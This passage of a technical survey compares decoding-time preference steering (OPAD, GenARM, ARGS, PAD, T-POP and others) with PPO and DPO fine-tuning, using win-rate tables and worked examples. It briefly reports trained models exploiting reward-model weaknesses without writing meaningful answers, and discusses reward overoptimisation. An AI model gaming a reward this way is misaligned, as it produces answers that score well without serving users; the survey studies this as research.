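PPO is also partly designed to keep the shift small, since its objective penalises KL divergence from the starting model. Mistral-7B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, which left less to change. The early peak in OPAD's curve fits what Lin and colleagues found for fine-tuned models. It also fits the toy model of text for adults and children, in which the log-ratio shrank once the answer showed the preference.

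### Is alignment superficial?

The low number of shifted positions supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. The hypothesis became well known in 2023 through LIMA, a model that turned into a good assistant after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. Decoding methods rely on a similar assumption, because they add nothing to what the model knows.

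*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds only the superficial part of alignment to a pretrained model. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the model still did worse than the fully aligned one on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

The disagreement also comes from vague terms, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Critics had pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with far more fine-tuning than the hypothesis seems to allow. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace "knowledge" with a quantity measured in bits. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, for a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that performance:

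C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, an adapter or a compressed set of training examples, so the measure can be used to compare all three. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the experiments give upper bounds on its length. The experiments cover mathematics, translation and instruction following, and use three models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

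For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pretrained could perform strongly, but getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the later stages of training, far shorter programs reached the same level. This evidence supports the hypothesis that pretraining makes the performance possible, but it also suggests that fine-tuning makes that performance much easier to reach.

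That matters for written preferences because they are short. "The user is a child" adds 19 bytes to a prompt. Text this short can select a behaviour only if earlier training has made that behaviour easy to select, which is one more reason to start from an instruction-tuned model.

### OPAD and Linear Alignment against PPO and DPO

The direct comparisons date from 2024 and 2025 and use 7-billion-parameter models, so they are mainly of historical interest. Zhu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct with PPO and with DPO, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare these models' answers with OPAD's on 400 questions per dataset. The table gives the percentages of these comparisons that OPAD won and lost.

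| Task and model | Against PPO | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 35.8–42.3 | 37.0–36.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Mistral-7B | 26.3–20.3 | 22.0–16.8 |
| Summaries, Vicuna-7B | 39.8–26.2 | 40.5–19.8 |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | 32.3–19.3 | 35.8–20.3 |

With 400 questions, the margin of error on the difference between wins and losses is roughly six to nine points. All four HH-RLHF results are within that margin, including OPAD's loss to PPO on Vicuna, so the methods may be equally good on that task. OPAD's lead on summaries is too large to be due to chance.

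DPO did better than OPAD on summaries when scored by ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. On Mistral, DPO scored 0.27 and OPAD scored 0.18. DPO was trained on human judgements of summaries, while OPAD followed a written description of a good summary. GPT-4 preferred OPAD's summaries, possibly because that description matched GPT-4's criteria more closely than DPO's training data did.

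Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test for Linear Alignment on HH-RLHF, also with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Against PPO, Linear Alignment won 36% of comparisons and lost 26% on Vicuna, and won 27% and lost 25% on Mistral. It beat DPO by 17 points on Vicuna and 21 points on Mistral.

These Vicuna results are hard to reconcile with OPAD's. OPAD and Linear Alignment were almost tied in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, yet Linear Alignment beat one group's PPO model by ten points, while OPAD lost to the other group's by more than six. The most likely explanation is that the two PPO models differed in quality. PPO is sensitive to its settings, and neither group had much reason to tune a baseline thoroughly.

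Gao and colleagues also compared each method with the unchanged model, which received no description. The figures for plain prompting come from a separate test in the same paper.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, win–lose (%) | Mistral-7B, win–lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 31–16 | 28–17 |
| Linear Alignment | 41–19 | 35–19 |
| PPO | 32–17 | 36–18 |
| DPO | 31–24 | 29–19 |

On Vicuna, adding a descriptive paragraph to the prompt did about as well as PPO and better than DPO, both of which used 161,000 training examples. On Mistral, it roughly matched DPO and fell well short of PPO. Gao and colleagues suggest that the starting models already wrote better answers than those in the public preference data, so DPO had little to learn from that data. If so, the comparison reflects the limits of an old dataset more than those of fine-tuning.

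A model can be both fine-tuned and steered at decoding time. When Zhu and colleagues applied OPAD to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained with RLHF, it won 19.5% of comparisons with plain prompting on HH-RLHF and lost 16.5%. This 3-point lead is much smaller than the 20-point lead in the character tests. RLHF seems to have made the model helpful enough in general that amplification adds little, but it can't have taught the model which character a particular user will ask for.

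### Trade-off curves for trained methods

When a user has two preferences, methods can also be compared on how well they let the user set the balance between them. Luo and colleagues compared MATO with three trained methods on Qwen3-8B, varying the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. MORLHF trains a separate model by reinforcement learning for each pair of weights. RiC fine-tunes one model on prompts that state the preferences and their weights. MOD trains one model per preference and combines their predictions during decoding.

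All three trained methods produced smooth curves with well-spaced points, so changing the preference weights changed the answers predictably. Plain prompting and OPAD scored higher overall, but their points were unevenly spread. MATO combined high scores with better control than the other untrained methods. RiC also puts the weights in the prompt, and its smooth curve suggests that a model can learn what a weight of 0.6 means, but needs training to do so.

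The low scores of the trained methods are surprising because Luo and colleagues trained them on the training half of the same dataset, with the same two reward models that they later used for scoring. They suggest that the test questions differed from the training questions. They also say that the trained models were more prone to exploiting weaknesses in the reward models without writing meaningful answers, but that would normally raise the scores. The training runs may also have been weak. The evidence for smoother control is therefore more convincing than the evidence for lower quality.

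### A limit on what a better prompt can achieve

None of these experiments shows how close the best possible prompt could come to fine-tuning. *Align-Pro* (Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studies this question mathematically. A second language model, the prompter, rewrites the question x as x′, and the frozen model answers x′. The rewrite could simply add a preference description to x. The paper compares the average reward of these answers with the average reward of answers from π*, the exact solution to the RLHF objective for the same frozen model.

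Training adjusts the prompter to earn a high reward, with a penalty of λ times its KL divergence from its original version. Writing ρ_0 for the original prompter, ρ* for the trained one and π_ref for the frozen model, the bound is

gap ≤ r_max · TV(π*, π_ref) + r_max · TV(π_ref given x, π_ref given x′) − λ · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_0)

averaged over questions and, in the second term, over the original prompter's rewrites. Here r_max is the highest possible reward. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

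The first term measures how far the frozen model is from the fine-tuned one and does not depend on the prompter. The second term grows if the original prompter's rewrites change the answers a lot. The third term lowers the bound as training moves the prompter away from its starting point.

The bound can be loose, as in the blue-sky example. Suppose the reward is 1 for "like" and 0 for anything else. Fine-tuning would raise the probability of "like" from 0.05 to 0.60, while the prompter's only rewrite, adding "the user is a child", raises it to 0.15. The original prompter uses this rewrite half the time. With λ = 0.1, the trained prompter uses it 73% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.12, so the true gap is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. The bound is 0.55 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.59, which is correct but not much help, because the gap without any prompter is only 0.55.

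Trivedi and colleagues infer from the bound that a moderate change to the prompter can be enough to match RLHF. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it gives only an upper bound on the gap and doesn't ensure that a prompter can make the third term large enough to cancel the other two. In the example, even always using the rewrite would leave a gap of 0.45. Trivedi and colleagues leave to future work a lower bound, which would show what no prompt can achieve.

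In their experiments, small prompters trained with PPO rewrote questions for frozen 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to the frozen model's ordinary ones in 11 of 12 combinations of models and datasets, and the twelfth was a tie. Average rewards came close to those of models fine-tuned with RLHF. The method still requires training, but of a smaller model.

### A DPO-trained model in the same ratio

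The amplification formulas can also be applied to distributions from two models instead of two prompts. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a DPO-trained model as p_c and the same model before DPO as p_0. At each step, it applies the plausibility cutoff with α = 0.1 and picks the remaining token with the highest log-ratio, which amounts to using the strength formula with an unlimited s.

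Even a perfectly trained DPO model would still be influenced by the old model's probabilities, which is the paper's reason for not simply using it. In the earlier calculation of the ideal RLHF distribution with β = 1, "like" had the highest reward, but its probability was only 0.13 because it started at 0.05. Greedy decoding would therefore pick "scattered". Choosing the token with the highest log-ratio gives "like", because the starting probabilities cancel.

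The new method often improved substantially on ordinary decoding from the DPO model. On the open models OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B, GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers in 71.5% and 75.2% of comparisons. Human raters preferred them in 58.7% of comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The human study had 502 judgements spread over four baselines, so this figure is only just distinguishable from an even split. In one setting, with the smallest Qwen model, GPT-4 preferred the ordinary DPO answers.

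The choice of the second model matters a lot. When Berdoz and colleagues replaced the pre-DPO model with a smaller Llama chat model, the average reward on one dataset fell from 5.9 to below 3. Using two closely matched models keeps unrelated differences out of the ratio, as does comparing one model under two prompts. Results with PPO-trained models were mixed.

This approach is less flexible than a written preference because it can amplify only what the model learned from the training data. It also needs both sets of weights. But the log-ratio reflects human or AI judgements of actual answers instead of the model's interpretation of a sentence.

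### Moving a prompt's effect into the weights

If every request needs the same preference, keeping its description in the prompt and running two passes per token is wasteful. Context distillation trains the model to behave as if the description were in the prompt. A frozen copy of the model sees the description and produces p_c. A second copy, with distribution p_θ, does not see it and is trained to minimise KL(p_c ‖ p_θ), averaged over many questions and partial answers. If training succeeds, the new p_0 equals the old p_c. Askell and colleagues used this method in 2021 to build the effect of their long assistant prompt into the weights.

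Context distillation copies plain prompting, including its weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) instead creates training pairs by having the model answer each question twice, once with a prompt that encourages a quality and once with a prompt that discourages it. RLCD labels the first answer as better without using a judge, trains a reward model on the pairs and then applies reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues use a similar method with opposite prompts, but score the pairs with the log-ratio and train with DPO.

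SAMI (self-supervised alignment with mutual information) trains a model so that each answer is more probable under the principles that prompted it than under other principles. The user still supplies a description, but the trained model responds to it more strongly. This should widen the gap between p_0 and p_c, much as amplification does at decoding time.

Steered answers can also serve as training data, as Berdoz and colleagues showed with alignment-aware decoding. They started from a model trained with DPO on a tenth of a preference dataset. For each question in that tenth, they labelled an answer from their decoding method as preferred and an ordinary sample from the DPO model as rejected. After two rounds of DPO on these pairs, the model performed almost as well as one trained on the whole dataset, and it needed only ordinary decoding.

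The same method could work with a written preference, using amplified answers as the preferred half of each pair, but Berdoz and colleagues did not test this. The trained model would also pick up the faults of amplification. For example, a model trained on strongly steered answers for toddlers might begin every answer to a child with "WOWZA!"

### When to train and when to prompt

Fine-tuning is the better choice when the model lacks a skill. A prompt can supply a few missing facts, but amplifying a request for careful mathematics won't help a model that can't do the mathematics. If none of several sampled answers comes close to what the user wants, and rewording the description doesn't help, there is probably nothing useful to amplify.

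Fine-tuning also suits requirements that must hold for everyone. A company that wants its assistant to refuse dangerous requests doesn't want the refusal to depend on a sentence that a user or a programming error could remove. When a fixed preference applies to millions of requests, training the model once soon costs less than steering it on every request.

Written preferences are better than fine-tuning for tastes that differ between users or change from one request to the next. Fine-tuning would need suitable examples for each audience, and the user would still need a way to tell the model which audience is reading.

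## Comparison with decoding guided by a trained reward model

Decoding guided by a trained reward model is a third option, between fine-tuning a model and steering it with a description. Developers leave the main model frozen and train a second network on human or AI judgements. The second network then influences each token the main model writes.

### One formula, two sources of reward

Most of these methods choose the next token with the same kind of formula as OPAD:

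p(v) ∝ p_ref(v) · exp( r(v) / β )

Here p_ref is the frozen model's distribution, r(v) is the reward for adding token v to the answer so far, and a larger β keeps the result closer to p_ref. In OPAD, p_ref is p_c and the reward is the log-ratio. Methods that use a second network as a trained scorer usually set p_ref to p_0 and take r(v) from that network.

The formula works the same way wherever the reward comes from. If a trained scorer gave every token a reward equal to that token's log-ratio, and the program started from p_c, the result would be the same as OPAD's. In practice, the two methods differ in how much work it takes to obtain the reward, which preferences the reward covers and what errors it contains.

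### Scoring each candidate token

In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) took the most direct approach. They trained an ordinary reward model on the HH-RLHF conversations, which contain about 112,000 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The model agreed with the human choice on 74.6% of held-out pairs.

At each step of ARGS, the program takes the frozen language model's ten most probable tokens, appends each one to the text so far, and has the reward model score the ten resulting texts. It then adds w times each reward to the language model's score for that token and picks the token with the highest total. The weight w corresponds to 1/β. A 128-token answer requires 1,280 reward scores, but the reward model can be much smaller than the main model. With OPT-2.7B as the main model, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding.

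On a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. This is weak evidence of better answers because the same reward model guided decoding and scored the results. GPT-4, a more independent judge, judged ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding on 64.3% of 300 prompts, but at least as good as top-k sampling on only 54.3%. Both percentages include ties, so ARGS may have won fewer than half of the comparisons with top-k sampling.

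As Khanov and colleagues raised w, the weight on the reward, the average reward rose to a peak and then fell, and the answers became less coherent with their prompts. They suspect that a high weight favours short-term gains. The program maximises the scores of unfinished texts, whereas the average reward is calculated from finished ones.

### Why a scorer of complete answers is unreliable on fragments

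A reward model of this kind learns only from complete answers, so its training doesn't establish what score a fragment like "Sunlight is" should get. The score may be low because the fragment explains nothing, or it may depend on something superficial, such as a polite opening.

A decoder should choose the next token by how good the finished answer is likely to be, and even a perfect judge of the words already written would not measure that. For example, an answer to a question about the sky might begin with "There are two reasons". This phrase contains no information about the sky, but it often leads to a well-organised answer.

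Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, found that ARGS had trouble generating long answers and often produced gibberish as they got longer. One remedy is to complete the answer from each candidate token and score the completions. Transfer-Q does this for ten candidates at each step, but to save time it generates only 20 more tokens for each, so the reward model still scores fragments, though longer ones. Transfer-Q is also slow, taking 130.5 seconds to generate a 128-token answer in the same tests, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS.

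### Learning the value of a partial answer

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network to predict the value V of a partial answer, which ARGS does not do. V is the average reward of the finished answer if the frozen model writes the rest.

This network, the prefix scorer, was trained in two ways. In the first, the frozen model writes complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict the final score from every earlier point in the answer. The second uses the fact that the expected final score of a partial answer equals the average expected score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. It can learn from answers that the frozen model did not write.

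They then proved that the best next-token distribution for their objective is

p(v) ∝ p_ref(v) · exp( λ · V(text so far, v) )

with λ in place of 1/β. Suppose the reward is 1 if a child would understand the finished answer and 0 otherwise. After "like", the frozen model succeeds 80% of the time, and after "scattered" or "made" it succeeds 30% of the time. At λ = 5, the formula raises "like" from 0.05 to 0.39.

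Reweighting whole answers with the same reward and the same λ would raise it only to 0.12. The value V is calculated as if the rest of the answer will not be steered, whereas whole-answer reweighting accounts for later steering, which can also improve an answer that starts with "scattered". Token-level control with V therefore doesn't solve the RLHF problem exactly, and Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-level objective is more restrictive.

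Another version of the method works in blocks. The frozen model writes K alternative continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the program keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. When the reward was the length of the answer, six candidates per block did about as well as choosing the best of 50 complete answers.

The results on human preferences were weaker than those on length, which is easy to predict. For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-level control improved little on the other methods. The block version helped substantially but still didn't match best-of-N, and the same was true for summaries. Smaller blocks generally gave worse results, as one would expect if short fragments are hard to judge. On complete answers from the test set, the prefix scorers identified the preferred one about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Mudgal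 and colleagues attribute the scorers' lower accuracy to noisy training data.

The scorer has a practical advantage in that it can work with models other than the one it was built for. It performed about as well as best-of-N when used with a larger model in the same family without retraining.

### Reward models that output token scores directly

GenARM trains the reward model itself to work token by token. Xu and colleagues define the reward of an answer as its log-probability under a second language model π_r:

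r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t given x and all earlier tokens)

Training uses the same pairs and the same kind of loss as an ordinary reward model, pushing the total for the preferred answer above the total for the rejected one. Because the total is a sum over tokens, judgements about complete answers teach π_r to score every token on the way. Each step of decoding then needs one pass through each model:

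p(v) ∝ p_ref(v) · π_r(v)^(1/β)

GenARM requires the reward to be a log-probability. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be put in this form by subtracting a suitable constant from all the rewards for a question, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The proof concerns complete answers, but GenARM rescales the probabilities after every token, so it has the same gap between single tokens and whole answers as the strength formula.

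Multiplying the two models' distributions can also make the writing more cautious. In the main test, π_r began as a copy of the frozen model, so before any training the formula at β = 1 gives p_ref squared, which is the same as halving the temperature. Some of GenARM's advantage may come from this effect, as with MATO.

The main test used 300 HH-RLHF prompts, and GPT-4 judged the responses against those of a DPO-trained version of the same 7-billion-parameter model. CARDS, the third method in the table, generates short segments and selects among them with a reward model for complete answers.

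| Method | Against DPO, win–lose (%) | Seconds for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4–70.7 | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0–63.6 | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 37.9–54.0 | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 48.0–45.1 | 7.3 |

GenARM's three-point lead over DPO could easily be due to chance with only 300 prompts, so the two are best treated as equal. The other methods' losses are far too large to be due to chance. They are the clearest evidence that scoring fragments with a reward model trained on complete answers harms performance.

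A small reward model can also guide a large language model. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter π_r to guide a 70-billion-parameter model and recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO training gave the larger model on a general instruction benchmark. GenARM also beat best-of-16 sampling that used a reward model of the same size. Comparing p_c with p_0 needs no training, but it takes two passes through the large model per token, while GenARM takes one pass through the large model and one through the small reward model.

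### Rewards that depend on the user's preference

To handle several preferences, GenARM trains one reward model for each and multiplies their probabilities, using the user's weights as exponents. *PARM* (2025) uses a single reward model instead. According to *UniARM* (2026), a later method in the same line, PARM mixes sets of parameters within that model according to the user's weights. The user supplies numbers rather than a sentence, and the developers choose the preferences in advance.

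In *PAD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a reward model that takes a written preference as input. They started from Llama-3-8B and trained it on three datasets of judged answers, placing synthetic user descriptions before the questions. Training has two stages. The first teaches the network general features of text, such as how expert or informative it is. The second freezes those features and teaches the network to turn a user description into weights on them.

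During decoding in PAD, the frozen language model proposes ten tokens. The reward for each is a weighted log-ratio between the trained reward model and the same network before training. This resembles log p_c − log p_0, except that the difference comes from training on judgements rather than from a sentence in the prompt. The program adds β times the reward to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. A larger β therefore strengthens the steering in PAD, whereas it weakens the steering in the formula for OPAD and GenARM.

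The comparison with plain preference prompting is the most relevant one here. Each cell gives GPT-4's win rate for prompting and then for PAD.

| Test | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups, one preference at a time | 70% → 74% | 90% → 92% | 74% → 88% | 78% → 84% |
| P-Soups, all three together | 70% → 63% | 87% → 87% | 71% → 83% | 76% → 78% |
| HelpSteer2, one preference at a time | 56% → 62% | 82% → 87% | 86% → 92% | 75% → 80% |
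| HelpSteer2, all three together | 51% → 43% | 82% → 77% | 47% → 88% | 60% → 69% |

With one preference at a time, PAD scores higher in every comparison. With all three together, its average is higher only because of humour, and its answers are less helpful than those produced by prompting. The improvement is modest given that PAD requires training an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which also makes generation two to three times slower and uses about 17 gigabytes of extra memory.

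Chen and colleagues also tested PAD on preferences absent from training, which combined the qualities expert, informative and creative, or their opposites. PAD beat plain prompting on all eight combinations. Their theory limits this generalization, because its error bound grows with the distance between a new preference and the nearest one in training. Describing a preference in the main model's prompt also has limits, but they depend on the model's much broader instruction tuning.

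### Direct comparisons with prompt-derived rewards

Zhu and colleagues compared OPAD with best-of-16 sampling, in which a reward model based on DeBERTa-large picks the best of 16 answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged the first four rows, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the rest.

| Task and model | OPAD against best-of-16, win–lose (%) |
|---|---|
| Summaries, Vicuna-7B | 25.5–24.0 |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | 29.3–36.3 |
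| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 25.3–36.3 |
| HH-RLHF, Mistral-7B | 30.0–26.3 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 19.5–26.5 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.5–14.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5–21.8 |

Neither method is better overall. With 400 questions per row, three of these gaps are larger than chance would easily explain. Best-of-16 leads on HH-RLHF with Vicuna and, narrowly, with the smallest Llama, while OPAD leads with the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

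The comparison favoured the trained reward model, which had learned from human judgements on both tasks, as good a match as a reward model is likely to get. Best-of-16 also had the advantage of far more computation, since it writes sixteen answers while OPAD makes two passes over one. A draw under these conditions is a good result for OPAD, but it covers only general helpfulness and summarising, where reward models are easy to find.

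The comparison in *REAR* better isolates the effect of the reward from that of the search method, because both scores were used to rank sampled answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the log-ratio score with Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, a strong general reward model about the same size as their language model, and the log-ratio score did better on three of four tasks. Those tasks mostly test whether answers follow one user's stated wishes, while a general reward model is trained on what people tend to like. A reward model trained to take stated preferences into account, like PAD's, would be a stronger baseline.

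Zhang and colleagues didn't run *REAR*'s tree search with Skywork, because such reward models typically give no reliable scores for unfinished text.

### How each kind of reward fails

A trained reward model makes mistakes, so any method that selects for high scores will also select some answers whose scores are too high. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then scores about 2.5 of those standard deviations above average, but its true quality is only about 1.25 above average.

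Rare, large errors are worse. If one answer in a thousand is nonsense that the reward model scores very highly, a sample of 16 answers includes such an answer less than 2% of the time, but a sample of 1,000 includes one 63% of the time, and the program will pick it.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, observed a similar effect with real reward models. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate many answers for a given user, used each of four general reward models to choose one, and measured how closely the choice matched the user's own text. As the pool grew, the reward models' choices stopped improving or got worse on this measure. Choosing by the measure itself kept improving the match, so the larger pools did contain closer matches. Part of that improvement is luck, though, since a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that shares the user's wording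 by accident. The result also doesn't prove that the reward models scored bad writing highly, since they may have chosen good answers that didn't sound like the user.

A more familiar weakness is that steering can make answers longer, as it did when Mudgal and colleagues steered towards helpfulness and harmlessness. A length penalty kept the answers short but lowered the win rate, so part of the apparent gain had come with the extra words. In PAD, raising β increased the reward scores at first, but past a certain point the helpfulness and harmlessness scores fell.

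Choosing among complete answers limits the damage from overfitting to the reward, because best-of-N can move the distribution by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a bound that Mudgal and colleagues use. For 16 answers, the limit is 1.84. When selection is done in blocks, the limit applies to each block, so a 128-token answer in four blocks can move by up to 7.3. Token-level steering has no such limit. Mudgal and colleagues compared methods only at divergences below 10 because models beyond that point show significant signs of overfitting to the reward.

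A prompt-derived reward has no training set of judgements to overfit. But if the model misinterprets the description, the reward will be wrong too, as with the toddler talk. A search can also favour text that the reward scores too highly, such as the stray code fragment with its high log-ratio.

A user who sees toddler talk can rewrite the preference and try again within seconds. A reward model's bias toward long answers affects everyone who uses the model, and correcting it requires new training data or a second reward to counteract the first. The bias is also harder to notice when, as in ARGS, the same reward model guides decoding and provides the main measure of success.

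### Learning from a user's choices

Drift and EXACT need a record of past choices, which a new user doesn't have. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small reward model while the person uses the system and keeps the language model frozen.

For each question, T-POP writes two answers side by side. For each token of the first answer, it chooses the candidate with the best combination of probability and current estimated reward. For the second, it also adds a bonus for candidates whose reward is uncertain, so that the user's choice between the two answers will be informative. The user picks one, and the program retrains the reward model on all the choices so far, which it can do in the background while the user carries on. Once the user stops giving feedback, the program freezes the reward model and writes only the first kind of answer.

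Qu and colleagues report that T-POP clearly outperformed plain prompting, Linear Alignment and Amulet, and kept improving with more feedback. But GPT-4o simulated the users and was also one of the two judges, so T-POP could have learned one judge's preferences directly. T-POP also has the same weakness as ARGS, because its reward model learns from choices between complete answers and then scores partial ones.

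Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, avoid fragments. Their method, UserAlign, generates a fixed pool of about 20 answers and has the user compare a few pairs. It assumes that the user's choices are consistent and free of error, so each choice rules out every possible taste that disagrees with it. This keeps the number of questions low, but a careless click can rule out the right answer.

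Ma and colleagues learn from a user's existing history instead of live feedback. Their ranking model has 1 to 30 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for the general reward models. It can be this small because it scores each candidate answer using internal numbers that the language model has already computed for the question, the user's history and the answer, so it doesn't have to process any text itself. Its training target was word overlap with what each user actually wrote.

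On all nine datasets, the small ranking model chose better than the four general reward models. Training on the grading measure gave it an advantage, so Ma and colleagues also scored the choices with a second overlap measure, and it still did better. The ranking model can also guide the choice of tokens when the language model is unsure what to write next, but this recovers only part of the benefit of choosing from a full pool.

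A simpler way to personalise a reward model is to put the user's past choices in its prompt, with the chosen and rejected answers labelled. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models use the labels. They swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the examples, so that the examples described a user with the opposite taste. On average, 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap stayed the same.

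The models did use the examples. On one dataset, including them raised a Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before, instead of learning which answers the user liked. Their alternative stores each choice in a small set of temporary weights, strengthening the response to the chosen answer and weakening the response to the rejected one. It improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

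The swap test used labelled examples rather than written descriptions. A written description such as "The user is a child" gives the preference directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it from pairs of answers.

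## How strength, model size, context length and evaluation affect the results

Someone has to choose how strongly to amplify a written preference. In OPAD, the steering strength s is 1/β, so a smaller β steers the model more strongly. Zhu and colleagues tried three values of β on questions that the model answers as a researcher, manager, poet or talk show host.

| β | Strength s | Win (%) | Lose (%) | Tie (%) |
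|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 55.5 | 7.3 | 37.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 57.0 | 18.8 | 24.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 39.0 | 48.8 | 12.2 |

The opponent is almost certainly plain prompting, since the first row nearly matches OPAD's 56.0–7.5 record against it. Raising s from 0.5 to 1 added almost no wins and more than doubled the losses. At s = 2, OPAD lost more often than it won. The judge only had to pick the answer that better fitted the role, so these losses reflect worse imitation rather than less helpful answers. OPAD has no cutoff to exclude implausible tokens, which may be part of the reason.

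### The same curve in other methods

Amulet did best at 40 to 80 rounds, or strengths of about 4 to 5, and got worse with more rounds. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra rounds overfit a utility that only approximates the real preference. They also varied Amulet's constants α and λ one at a time, with "creative" as the preference and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model. For both constants, the score was best at 2, fell between 2 and 4, and then levelled off.

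It looks odd that both should peak at the same value, because α strengthens the steering and λ restrains it. The recursion that puts Amulet on the strength scale explains it. After 60 rounds, the constants give these strengths:

| α | λ | Strength s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 2 | above 100 |
| 2 | 1 | above 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 |

Both sweeps run along the same scale in opposite directions, and the best score is in the middle of both. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern at the extremes of MATO, where results dropped when they set α to 0, which switches off the amplification, and when they set λ to 0, which removes the restraint.

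REAR is less sensitive to λ. On explicit preferences, best-of-16 scored 71.9, 72.3, 74.1 and 71.4 at λ = 3, 10, 20 and 50, all within three points of each other and well above greedy decoding's 67.0. Varying λ over the same range changed accuracy on three mathematics tests by a point or less. REAR only chooses among answers that the model wrote by plain prompting, so a bad setting can't add bad sentences to them.

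The curves bend because the log-ratio is only a proxy for the preference. A parent wants a certain amount of childishness in an answer for a child, but the log-ratio has no such optimum, so increasing s keeps raising the probability of "like" even after the answer is childish enough. In the blue-sky example, suppose again that the ideal probabilities of "scattered", "made" and "like" are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The KL divergence of this ideal from the steered distribution is 0.57, 0.13, 0.02, 0.23 and 0.60 at s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. At s = 4 the result is slightly worse than plain prompting, although the log-ratio puts the three tokens in the right order. Any error in the log-ratio, such as the code fragment, makes the result start to worsen at a lower s.

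No single value of s is safe everywhere. OPAD lost at 2, while Amulet peaked above 4. The two groups used different models and scorers, but the descriptions probably matter too. A character sketch that tells the model it is no longer an AI should move the probabilities much further than a request to be creative, so the same s produces a larger total shift. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' data, the log-ratios were more spread out for characters than for general helpfulness. A strength chosen for one description may therefore be wrong for another. There is also a practical limit, because He and colleagues typically ran into numerical trouble at strengths of 4 or more.

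### Model size

Zhu and colleagues compared OPAD with plain prompting on seven models, using Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. Each cell gives the percentages of wins and losses.

| Model | Characters | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 30.3–22.8 | 32.5–24.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 56.0–7.5 | 43.5–27.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.5–15.3 | 46.8–25.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 39.5–12.5 | 35.5–27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.8–12.0 | 29.8–14.0 |
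| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.5–11.0 | 20.0–7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.0–15.0 | 19.5–16.5 |

The OPAD paper concludes that the method works best on mid-sized models, which know enough to answer but don't fully follow instructions. It argues that smaller models lack the ability and larger ones already do what the description asks. The Vicuna results partly support the claim about larger models. The margin on characters falls from 48.5 points at 7 billion parameters to 27 at 33 billion, and the margin on HH-RLHF peaks at 13 billion before dropping to 8.

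The claim about small models is based only on Pythia-2.8B, which comes from a different family whose standard releases have no instruction tuning. The Llama models are all instruction-tuned, and the smallest of them gained the most on both tasks. Pythia's small gain is probably due more to missing instruction tuning than to its size.

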